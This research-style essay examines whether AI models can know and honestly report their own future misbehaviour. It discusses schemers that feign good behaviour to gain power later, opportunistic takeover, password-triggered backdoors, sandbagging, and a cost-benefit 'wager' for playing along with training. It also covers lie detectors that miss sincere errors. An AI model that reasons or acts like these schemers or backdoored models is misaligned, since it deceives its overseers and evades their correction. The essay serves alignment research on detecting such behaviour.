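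Even a good planner predicts its behaviour only in the situations its plans cover, and it may rely on an assumption about how it will choose. A chess program normally assumes that it will choose later moves by the standards it uses now. An agent that likewise assumes its aims will stay the same will predict its own behaviour well until they change.

### Four ways to become dangerous

How much a model could tell us depends a great deal on how its bad behaviour comes about.

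The clearest case of self-knowledge is a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training to gain power or freedom later. Suppose the coding model already intends to plant a fault once nobody is checking, and writes good code now so that the company will deploy it. The plan affects which jobs it seeks, what it tells reviewers and how carefully it checks whether the logs are off. Because the model uses this information in many ways, it is lying if it says it would never sabotage anything.

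Yet even the schemer doesn't fit the signs perfectly. A reviewer gives a piece of code the same mark whether or not the model that wrote it intends to cause trouble later, so the intention doesn't change which code scores best. The intention matters to the model's own goal and affects the training loss only by giving the model a motive to work well. If the signs were strict requirements, they might exclude the schemer, which is the clearest case of a model that knows what it will do. The signs were not proposed as necessary conditions, and this case is a good reason not to treat them that way and to read the argument above as a guide to where self-knowledge is unlikely.

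Alexa Pan discusses harder cases in *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* (LessWrong, 4 December 2025). One is an AI that decides to seize power only when it realises that it can. This might happen if developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training data, so that the idea rarely occurred to it. The AI would behave modestly until an obvious opportunity forced it to consider seizing power, and would then decide to do it.

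Before that moment the opportunist has no plan to report, and its training never required it to predict what it would do. But it might be able to work out the answer. If a question describes the opportunity in enough detail, the model could go through the same deliberation and truthfully answer that it would take the opportunity. A general question such as "Would you ever seize power?" gives it much less to deliberate about. The model might also reason differently about a described opportunity than about a real one, and the question might give it the idea.

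Pan also mentions an AI with a secret loyalty that a password activates. The AI may be unaware of the loyalty until it sees the password, and act on it afterwards. Whoever planted the loyalty presumably trained the model on inputs containing the password, so the intended response lowered the loss on those inputs. That explains why the model has the response, but the model may have no active representation of it when processing an ordinary input. Imagining the situation wouldn't help either, because the model would have to guess the password from an astronomical number of possible phrases. If the model had instead learned, as a fact, that it was waiting for a password, it would resemble a human sleeper agent, and it would be lying if it denied the loyalty.

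Such triggers can also arise by accident. In a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment that mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes in a model's training data. The model behaved normally except when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts, when it became misaligned. The experiment shows how a model can pass ordinary safety tests and keep a trigger that the testers don't know about, but not whether the model could have named the trigger.

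In the remaining case, an AI's values change after it has done a lot of philosophy or learned how humans have treated AIs. Its weights may stay the same, with all the change coming from the text it reads and writes. To predict its later values, the AI might have to do most of that thinking in advance, which would probably exceed ELK's limit on running time. It could offer a rough forecast, for example that long reflection tends to make systems like itself more critical of their instructions. That forecast would be honest, but it wouldn't be enough to determine whether this AI would end up sabotaging its work.

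### Unknowing misalignment

Pan calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. It is unknowingly misaligned if its human overseers are more confident than it is that it will behave egregiously, and more confident about the goals behind that behaviour. Suppose an AI puts the chance that it would ever try to seize power at 5 percent. It is unknowingly misaligned if staged tests have persuaded its overseers that the chance is 60 percent, but not if they also think the chance is 5 percent, even though it knows the same amount about itself in both cases.

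This comparison suits Pan's question of whether people who discover such a fact should tell the AI. But it leaves out an important possibility for ELK, because the people who most need a truthful reporter are those who haven't discovered the problem themselves.

Pan argues that an AI that doesn't know its own goals can still be dangerous, because scheming does not require confident self-knowledge. The AI may reason that it could turn out to have some long-term goal, in which case power would be very useful, and that if it has no such goal, nothing it does now matters much. So it goes along with training in case it does have one. Pan compares this to a person who freezes their eggs in case they later want children.

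We can write the wager as an inequality. Let q be the AI's credence that it has such a goal, G what it would gain in that case from having played along, and c what it would lose otherwise. Playing along is worthwhile if

qG > (1 − q)c.

If c is zero, any positive q is enough. With q = 0.1, G = 100 and c = 5, the two sides are 10 and 4.5, so the AI still plays along. But the argument depends heavily on c being small. An AI that is probably well-intentioned might value openness with its developers, and deceiving them would then be a real loss. The wager also assumes that the AI already cares about satisfying goals it may discover later, and it isn't obvious why an AI with no long-term goals would.

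An uncertain schemer doesn't know what it would do with power, but it does know that it is playing along to keep its options open. An honest reporter could reveal that strategy even though the eventual behaviour remained unknown.

Pan thinks an AI could notice its own bad behaviour and conclude that it would behave badly in future, but gives two reasons why it might not. Different copies of a model may not share memories, so one copy may never learn what another has done. And an AI that has cheated to get a better score has only weak evidence that it would try to take over.

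Pan also estimates how common unknowing misalignment will be among misaligned AIs in the near future, by multiplying three guesses:

- a 25 percent chance that the AI can't learn its values by introspection, using privileged access to its internal states;
- a 30 percent chance that it can't work them out from its past behaviour or by reasoning about future situations;
- a 60 percent chance that it can't discover them through extensive experiments on itself, while humans can.

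Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, or 4.5 percent. Pan describes them as very quick guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be about 0.6 percent if each guess were halved and about 15 percent if each were 50 percent larger.

Multiplying the guesses is also valid only if each one is made assuming the earlier failures have happened. An AI that is bad at introspection is probably also worse than average at reasoning about itself. If the chance of the second failure given the first were 60 percent instead of 30, the result would double to 9 percent.

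Pan's 4.5 percent estimate requires that humans can find out what the AI can't, and this requirement is part of the 60 percent. On Pan's figures, the chance that the AI is ignorant of its values, whatever humans know, is between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. The estimate also covers only AIs whose goals are fairly coherent across situations. A commenter on the post suggested dropping that restriction and counting models that pursue bad goals only in certain contexts. The commenter thought ignorance would then be very plausible, because a model in one persona can't inspect all the personas it might later adopt. Pan agreed. The 4.5 percent therefore doesn't measure how often models are unaware of a particular trigger or bad habit, which may be far more common.

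### Why a lie detector misses sincere mistakes

A lie detector seems like a natural way to check whether a model's denial is true. Many lie detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Researchers train the probe to distinguish activations recorded while the model tells the truth from those recorded while it states things it knows to be false. In another version, researchers ask the model whether it just lied, and the probe reads the activations at its yes-or-no answer.

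*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The schemer's denial meets this definition. The coding model without a plan also says something false when it denies that it would sabotage the task, but it has no contrary belief for a probe to find. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag this denial, because the model isn't lying. Pan makes the same point about unknowingly misaligned AIs, and adds that their overseers can't rely on confessions or on catching them thinking about what they will do.

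Tests of lie detectors tend to leave this case out by design. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the position it consistently takes as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sample five answers to each question and drop the question if the model's answer doesn't match the truth. Later statements count as honest if they agree with the default belief and as lies if they contradict it. The coding model would presumably deny all five times that it would sabotage anything. Its denial would count as honest by this definition, but the question would be dropped because the answer is false. Cooney and colleagues likewise test instructed lying with trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This is a sensible way to make sure that a false answer is a lie and not a mistake, but a good score on such a test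 is no evidence of how a detector handles sincere mistakes.

A detector may also miss the misbehaviour when it happens. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish deception intended to create a false belief from behaviour that merely has that effect. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining opens the door, without intending to mislead its owner. Models trained to misbehave at a trigger phrase may work the same way, and a detector that catches every strategic deception might miss such a reflex. Smith and colleagues add that such a model might know its triggered answer is false, or might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

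The difference shows up in models that researchers have trained to underperform on purpose, or sandbag. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with trained-in hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The makers of one sandbagging family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." Cooney and colleagues then trained models to do badly on maths questions in English while reasoning explicitly about doing so. On new problems, including maths disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle, these models reasoned about sandbagging 94 percent of the time on average. Because the training included written reasoning, that reasoning may not be what drives the behaviour. Even so, these models are much more likely than the earlier ones to represent their own tendency to underperform.

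Current detectors also miss many lies. When Cooney and colleagues told models to lie, three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. On models that had learned in training to hide something, including the maths sandbaggers, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Another AI model that read the models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

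Questioning a model can fail to reveal future sabotage because the model doesn't know it would sabotage the task, or because it lies and the detector misses the lie. Better detectors would solve only the second problem. If a share k of the models that would sabotage a task know that they would, and a detector catches a share t of lies, then questioning the models catches a share k × t. With k = 0.6 and t = 0.8, that is 48 percent. A perfect detector would raise it to 60 percent.

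Nobody has a good estimate of k. Cooney and colleagues give a reason to hope that it is high where it matters most. An AI may need to be aware of its goal in many contexts to carry out a sophisticated plan without getting caught. Pan's wager weakens this argument, since an AI could scheme without knowing exactly what it was scheming for, but it would probably still know that it was hiding something. Cooney and colleagues also think it is likely possible to train a model with misaligned goals that it isn't aware enough of to report, even if it is honest. They recommend auditing for such goals directly.

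Some evidence suggests that models often make sincere errors when they report on themselves. OpenAI has trained models to confess when they fail to follow instructions. According to *How confessions can keep language models honest*, confessions usually fail because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake, and seldom because it was trying to mislead. This is OpenAI's own reading of its results, and it concerns things the model has already done. Predicting what a model would do in an unfamiliar situation should usually be harder.

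A lie detector could still catch one kind of dishonesty in a model that doesn't know its own dispositions. If the model says it is certain that it would never sabotage a task, it is making a claim about its evidence as well as its behaviour. If it knows it is only guessing, the claim of certainty is a lie, even though the denial is sincere.

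## Questions about future behaviour that have no settled answer

When a model honestly answers "I don't know" to a question about its behaviour, it may be missing a fact, or the question may have no settled answer. The refund network has a fault on large weekend requests whether or not the system contains any knowledge of it, but the network's response to the next request isn't settled until the customer sends one.

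ELK's success condition treats the two cases alike, since the model doesn't know a better answer in either. The people asking should still care about the difference, because they can look for a fact the model doesn't know by running tests or reading the weights, but they need to ask a different question if the fact doesn't exist.

### Conditions that leave something out

Suppose a manager asks whether the refund network checks large requests. It checks them on weekdays but not at weekends, so neither "yes" nor "no" is right. The manager could instead ask what share of large requests it fails to check, but would have to say which requests to count. If large requests arrive evenly through the week, the network fails to check two in seven, or about 29 percent. If 60 percent of them arrive at weekends, it fails to check 60 percent, even though its weights are the same.

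The question "Would you sabotage this task if nobody could notice?" doesn't specify the instructions, what the model has read beforehand, or how the model would know that nobody could notice. Thousands of prompts fit the description, and the coding model might plant a bug after some and do honest work after others.

Even the complete text of a prompt may not fully determine how a model would respond. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that the usual computer arithmetic can give different totals when the same numbers are added in a different order. A computer that kept only three digits would round 1,001 to 1,000, so it would get 0 for (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 but 1 for 1 + (1,000 − 1,000). Real machines keep more digits and the discrepancies are tiny, but they could change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Strictly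 speaking, a model's weights determine its policy only in combination with a rule for doing the arithmetic.

### When only a probability is fixed

Language models usually pick each word at random, with some words more likely than others. The spam filter also makes its decisions at random. Its weights determine the 73 percent chance of blocking a "free prize" email, but not whether it will block tomorrow's copy. Someone who knew the starting number for the computer's random number generator could work that out, but that number isn't part of the filter.

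Asking how often a behaviour occurs would be safer than asking whether it will occur, because a yes-or-no answer can leave out a risk that is part of the model's latent knowledge. Suppose the coding model plants a bug in 1 percent of its runs on a certain kind of task, and its latent knowledge includes this rate. By the definition of honesty that Friedl and colleagues use, the model can honestly answer "no" about each of 300 such tasks, because each "no" is 99 percent likely to be right. On average, though, three of the 300 will contain bugs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, so the honest answer about the whole batch should be "yes".

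### Behaviour that depends on later events

An agent's behaviour next month will depend on what it has read by then and on any further training that changes its weights. If the weights stay the same, they determine how the agent would respond to each text, but not which texts it will read.

Suppose a coding agent skips its tests 50 percent of the time after an urgent message from a manager, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. If the chance of an urgent message is 20 percent, the overall rate is

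0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The 0.5 and the 0.05 describe the agent's policy, but the 0.2 describes the manager. If the manager became more patient, the overall rate would fall without any change in the agent. A reporter that gives only the overall rate could therefore be right about the agent's policy and still give the wrong rate because its estimate of the manager's behaviour was wrong. It is better to ask the reporter for the two conditional rates and estimate the manager's behaviour separately.

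### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model's answer becomes part of the text it reads next, so a forecast of its behaviour can alter that behaviour. Suppose the coding agent must announce how often it will skip its tests before it starts work, and announcing a high figure makes it more careful. If it announces the rate p, the actual rate is

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

An agent that announces a probability of 0 that it will skip its tests will skip them 80 percent of the time, and one that announces a probability of 1 will skip them 20 percent of the time. If the actual probability f(p) changes linearly with the announced probability p, then f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The forecast is accurate only when p = f(p), so 1.6p = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

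Researchers who didn't know the formula could find an accurate figure by repeated correction. They would make the agent announce a figure, measure the actual rate over many fresh runs, and use that rate as the next announcement.

| Announced rate | Actual rate | Error in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 too high |
| 0.32 | 0.608 | 0.288 too low |
| 0.608 | 0.435 | 0.173 too high |
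| 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.104 too low |

The announcements alternate between the two sides of 0.5, but each is 60 percent as far from 0.5 as the one before, so they converge to it. Repeated correction doesn't always converge. With f(p) = 1 − p, the consistent forecast is still 0.5, but correction starting from 0.8 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

Knowing the consistent forecast also isn't enough to work out how often the agent would skip its tests if it had announced no forecast. That rate might be 0.7, and a company that plans to use the agent without asking for forecasts would want to know it. The question "How often do you skip your tests?" also leaves out part of the condition, because it doesn't specify whether the agent has just answered it.

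A model's forecast of its own behaviour can come true because the model announced it. If a model always does what it has announced, then f(p) = p and every forecast is correct. A perfect record would show that the model follows its announcements, but would not show that it knew anything about itself beforehand.

Training a model to forecast well can introduce a bias. Trainers often use a proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. This works when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points* considers an AI whose forecasts do affect outcomes, and defines a fixed point as a prediction that equals the model's beliefs about the world after it has made the prediction. Such an AI can improve its score both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

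A small example shows the pull. Suppose f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, so the consistent forecast is 0.6, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the agent skipped its tests and 0 means it didn't. The expected penalty is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 2p² − 2.3p + 0.9,

which is smallest at p = 0.575, when the actual rate is 0.6125. The model scores best by announcing a figure that is slightly too low, because this pushes its behaviour further from an even chance and makes it easier to predict. (In the earlier example the consistent forecast happens to get the best score as well.) Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a remedy in which each training step ignores the effect of the forecast on the outcome. The model then gains only by moving its forecast towards the actual rate, and in this example it would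 settle at 0.6.

### When every announcement is wrong

Suppose a deterministic model must announce whether its next word will be "red" or "blue", and then always writes the other word. Neither announcement can be correct, even if the model knows its own rule and can truthfully report that it would write "blue" if it announced "red".

Having the model forecast a percentage doesn't help. If it writes "red" whenever it has announced a chance of red below 50 percent, and "blue" otherwise, the actual chance of red is 100 percent after a low forecast and 0 after a high one, so no forecast is correct. The test-skipping agent has a consistent forecast because its behaviour changes gradually as the forecast p changes. Its rate of skipping tests is above the forecast when p = 0 and below it when p = 1, so the two must be equal at some p in between. The contrary model has no such point because its chance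 of writing "red" jumps from 100 percent to 0.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used a general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, in a debate about the social sciences. Some scholars had argued that correct public predictions were impossible because people react to them. If economists publicly forecast a high price for wheat, for example, farmers may plant more and bring the price down. Grunberg and Modigliani replied that there can still be a price forecast that proves correct after everyone has reacted to it. That same year, Herbert Simon made a similar argument about published election forecasts.

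Critics objected that Simon's proof treats votes as a continuous quantity, although they come in whole numbers. The objection applies to language models too. A model that announces a whole percentage has only 101 possible forecasts, and none of them need be exactly right. But if its behaviour changes gradually from one forecast to the next, one of them should be close.

Later results are mixed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecasters use a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data.

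In this result, accuracy means that forecasts match outcomes on average, which is weaker than each forecast being right. Suppose a forecaster picks 49 or 51 percent at random and tells the contrary model that this is the chance it will write "red". The model writes "red" after every 49 and "blue" after every 51. About half the words are "red", which matches the average forecast, but each forecast is as misleading as before.

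### Choices that nobody can foretell to the chooser

Donald MacKay, a brain researcher, applied a related idea to human choice. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1959) discussed how scientists can study the brain much as they study the heart or the kidneys. In other work from that period, MacKay argued that even if the brain were completely deterministic, a choice would still be "logically indeterminate" for the person making it.

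An observer who knows everything about Ann's brain might calculate that she will choose tea. If Ann hears and believes the prediction, her brain is no longer in the state the observer used, so the calculation may no longer apply. The observer could allow for this and look for a prediction that would come true if Ann believed it. But if she didn't believe that prediction, it might be false, and then she would be right to reject it. MacKay concluded that before Ann chooses, no prediction exists that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

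The forecast of 0.5 in the earlier example has the same weakness, since it is correct only if the agent takes it into account. If the agent ignored the forecast it had announced, the rate might be 0.7 again.

The usual reply is that the observer can keep quiet. If she seals the word "tea" in an envelope and Ann then chooses tea, the prediction was correct, and MacKay did not deny that an observer could do this. His argument therefore limits what anyone can tell the chooser, but it doesn't show that there was nothing to know. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink asks whether such indeterminacy is ontic (in the world itself), epistemic (only in somebody's knowledge) or logical. In MacKay's story, Ann's choice is neither ontically nor epistemically indeterminate, because the outcome is fixed and the observer knows it.

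An unannounced forecast can also correctly predict what the contrary model will do. When the model announces "red", a researcher can write "blue" in an envelope and be right every time.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a stronger claim, that a free agent's actions may not always be predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't decide at random. This is hard to accept for a neural network if the forecast stays secret, because anyone with the weights, the exact input, the rule for doing the arithmetic and a powerful enough computer can run a copy to see what the network will do.

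### Predicting a choice while making it

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that people can't usefully predict their own choice while they are still making it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak and a strong version of this thesis. In the weak version, people must treat every option as a serious possibility while they are choosing. In the strong version, they also must not assign probabilities to the individual options.

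Levi uses a betting example. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee and prefers tea, and someone offers to sell her a bet that pays £10 if she chooses tea. She can buy the bet and choose tea, so she profits if it costs less than £10. If the price she would pay measures how likely she thinks the outcome is, she must be certain that she will choose tea. But then coffee was never a serious possibility, and the principles of rational choice have no options left to rule out. Levi concludes that such probabilities are of no use in Ann's decision, though he doesn't say that having them is contradictory.

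Rabinowicz answers in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) that being willing to take the bet and choose tea is different from being willing to take the bet on its own. If Ann has any doubt that she will choose tea, she may not want to pay £9.99 for a chance at £10. Levi replies that if the choice is under her control, she can take the bet and choose tea, so she has no reason to doubt that she will. If it isn't under her control, she is not deliberating, and he doesn't object to her predicting what she will do.

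Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the main arguments for it and suggests many theoretical uses for probabilities about one's own options. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova replies that Hájek has missed the most plausible version of the thesis. Liu and Price defend the thesis by appealing to the "transparency" of first-person thought. Roughly, when Ann asks herself whether she will choose tea, she looks at the reasons for choosing tea rather than at evidence about herself.

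Even if Levi is right, his argument doesn't apply to most questions about a model's dispositions. A coding agent deciding whether to write a tool today can predict whether it will use the tool next week, because it isn't making that choice yet. Similarly, a colleague with no say in Ann's choice can put the chance that she chooses tea at 70 percent. Levi's argument matters more if a model responds to "Would you do this?" by deliberating about whether to do it, because its answer may then report a decision instead of a disposition it already had.

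### Settled facts that are expensive to find

Other facts about a model are settled but may take an enormous amount of work to discover, such as whether any input exists that would trigger a certain behaviour.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers networks made of ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. It shows that deciding whether any permitted input to such a network gives an output with a chosen property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. This problem is in NP because one can check a proposed input by running the network on it. It is NP-complete because a quick method for solving it would also give a quick method for every other problem in NP.

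The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three statements, and the solver must make at least one statement in every clause true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, ReLUs can compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

For each clause, the network computes 0 if all three statements are false and 1 otherwise. It adds up the results for all n clauses, so it outputs n only if the input solves the puzzle. If we call that output misbehaviour, finding an input that triggers it means solving the puzzle.

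*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof, including its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1, and showed that the problem is still hard for networks with a single layer. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Each can be on or off, so r of them can form up to 2^r patterns.

Individual networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, partly because their search could ignore many of the units.

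Checking transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be harder still. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) proved in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that, for some idealised transformers, no algorithm can always decide whether there is an input the model accepts. Limiting the input length makes the question decidable, but it remains at least NP-complete for the same broad class. Bergsträßer and colleagues found that for transformers with fixed precision and no length limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem, even if P equals NP. The shortest input that triggers a behaviour may be far too long to write down. Deployed models accept only a limited amount of text, so the NP-completeness results are probably more relevant to them.

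Those results rule out a quick general method only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems in NP have no quick solution. Most researchers believe this, but it remains unproven. Researchers also used to rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that it doesn't extend to NP problems in general. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but not P ≠ NP itself.

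If a reporter's answer is that a trigger exists, the reporter can produce the trigger, and people can check the answer by running the model on it. But nobody knows a short method that works for every network to confirm that no trigger exists.

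## What experiments show about models predicting themselves

A language model's weights determine its dispositions, and researchers can test whether the model has usable information about any of them. They ask it for a self-prediction, which is a forecast of its own output or of how often it would behave in some way, and then run it to see what it does. Some experiments ask about one answer to one prompt. Others ask about a general tendency the model learned through finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or about how often the model does something across many situations. The results are moderately encouraging for single answers and trained tendencies but poor for rates.

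### Comparing the model with an outsider

A correct self-prediction is only weak evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself. If a model predicts that it would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it will be right, but so would any other model that made the same prediction about it. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, which a model has if it knows more about itself than an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, since people can tell that they are hungry without watching what they do.

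The same paper discusses a case that only looks like privileged access to a model's internal workings. After writing a sentence, a language model can correctly report its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. But a different model can infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and sentence. The reports also depend on superficial clues. A model told to write a "factual" sentence will generally say that its temperature is low.

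### Predicting a single answer

Most later work builds on an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) in *Looking Inward*, first released in 2024. They asked a model hypothetical questions about some property of the answer it would give to a prompt. For example, they might ask what the second character of its response would be if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. A model that would have said "Togo" should reply "o". Asking for the whole answer would have been too easy, because the model could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. The researchers also did not let the models reason in writing first.

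Before finetuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then finetuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six datasets and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

To test whether a model's predictions about itself relied on privileged access, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples contained everything useful, the two models should have predicted the first about equally well. Instead, each model predicted itself better than the others predicted it. Llama 70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama 70B, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

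A further experiment makes it less likely that the models had just memorised facts about themselves. After a model had learned to predict itself, the researchers finetuned it again to change its behaviour, without giving it any new facts about that behaviour. Its self-predictions moved towards the new behaviour, whereas predictions based on memorised facts would still have matched the old behaviour.

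Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself by first working out internally what it would say, then identifying the property of that answer it was asked about. This would be the same method as the refund system's pretend request, but inside a language model.

Models were bad at predicting their own long answers, such as stories, and GPT-4o did not beat the simple guessing baseline even at predicting the third word of its output. Training on self-prediction also did not help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. The researchers note that one model's failure to predict a fact about another doesn't prove that no outside observer could derive it from the data. Their controls support the claim that a trained model can use information about its own next short answer that a different model did not recover from thousands of examples.

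### Similar models predict each other

Another explanation for the advantage is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. Suppose model A gives the same answer as model B to 90 percent of questions, and the same answer as model C to 60 percent. Each model predicts A by answering the question itself and assuming that A would do the same. A is right every time, B 90 percent of the time and C 60 percent. A beats C by 40 points, but its method doesn't require knowing that it is predicting itself.

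*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models with this problem in mind. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can measure to which of two sentences it assigns the higher probability and compare that with its answer when asked which is grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, both for grammar and for predicting words.

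This result weakens the case for introspection more than the case for asking models to predict their own behaviour. A model that answers the question itself and reports the result has given accurate information about its behaviour, even if a nearly identical model could have done the same. The first concern for ELK is whether the model has this information to report. Comparing the model with another matters when someone claims that it has a special ability to examine itself.

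In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) agrees that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions. But he thinks these experiments don't show a model observing its own processing. He would call a statement of the form "if I were given X, I would do Y" self-modelling or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to the model's current internal states.

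In one of his own experiments on those states, he found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

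Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on self-prediction. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said no, but it tended to accept the word as intended when he also added the activation pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation. So the model was apparently checking the word against traces of what it had been about to say. If so, it used information about its own behaviour for something other than producing that behaviour, although the answer concerned was only moments away. Detecting a present state would not let a model predict how it would act next month, and Lindsey stresses that even this limited ability fails most of the time.

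### Self-prediction without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without finetuning them on their own behaviour. In two of the four tasks, the model had to predict what it would output, and in the other two it had to infer what led to a given output.

| Task | What the model had to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Name a particular word in its coming answer | 38.2–60.4% |
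| Ethical dilemmas | Predict how it would choose after reasoning in writing | 54.1–70.3% |
| Prompt recognition | Pick the version of a question that led to its answer | 36.3–60.7% |
| Clues | Guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of itself | 91.0–99.2% |

The models generally predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. However, unlike the peers in the experiment by Binder and colleagues, these peers had not trained on the target model's behaviour. The comparison also didn't match models for similarity. It therefore shows an advantage over uninformed outsiders, which is a weaker finding than privileged access.

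In the ethical dilemmas task, the model had to forecast a decision that it would normally reach after a long chain of reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts came closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers did. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have latent access to their longer-term behaviour. But they measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses option A 60 percent of the time after reasoning. An immediate answer that gives A a 95 percent chance is penalised by about 0.56, while a forecast of 50 percent is penalised by only 0.02. A model that gave less extreme probabilities when asked to predict itself would therefore improve its score even if its forecasts contained no information about the later decision.

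They also finetuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to begin its replies to certain questions with arbitrary labels. The model could then correctly answer "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never seen that question in training. This could be self-knowledge, but each test prompt contained the original question, which may simply have triggered the trained response, as a model might misbehave when asked about its own trigger phrase. The researchers also restricted the model's answers to the 50 labels.

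Other recent results conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model learned to predict its own behaviour, but the other model predicted that behaviour equally well after training on the same claims. The training data therefore explain the improvement, and there is no sign that either model had privileged access to its own behaviour. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed.

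### Describing a trained tendency

A model might fail to predict a particular word it will output and still correctly describe its tendency to take risks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models on multiple-choice decisions in which they always took the riskier option. The examples never mentioned risk or described the behaviour. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, without showing them any of their past choices, the models used words such as "bold" and "reckless". Models finetuned to write insecure code described themselves as sometimes doing so. Others could describe the goal they had learned for a conversational game, to get the user to say a certain word.

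The team also gave some models backdoors, meaning behaviours that appear only after a trigger. In multiple-choice tests, the models had some ability to report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, and they could pick the trigger from a list. But when the researchers asked an open question, such as which prompt would make the model write malicious code, the models couldn't name the trigger unless their training had included some examples in reverse order. This is probably because ordinary training examples all run from the trigger to the behaviour, and models often fail to recall a link in the opposite direction.

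A model that can recognise its trigger on a list has some usable information about the disposition, so by the criterion of more than one use, the disposition is at least partly represented. The researchers could put the trigger on the list because they had planted it, but this test would be little help to an auditor who didn't already suspect the right trigger.

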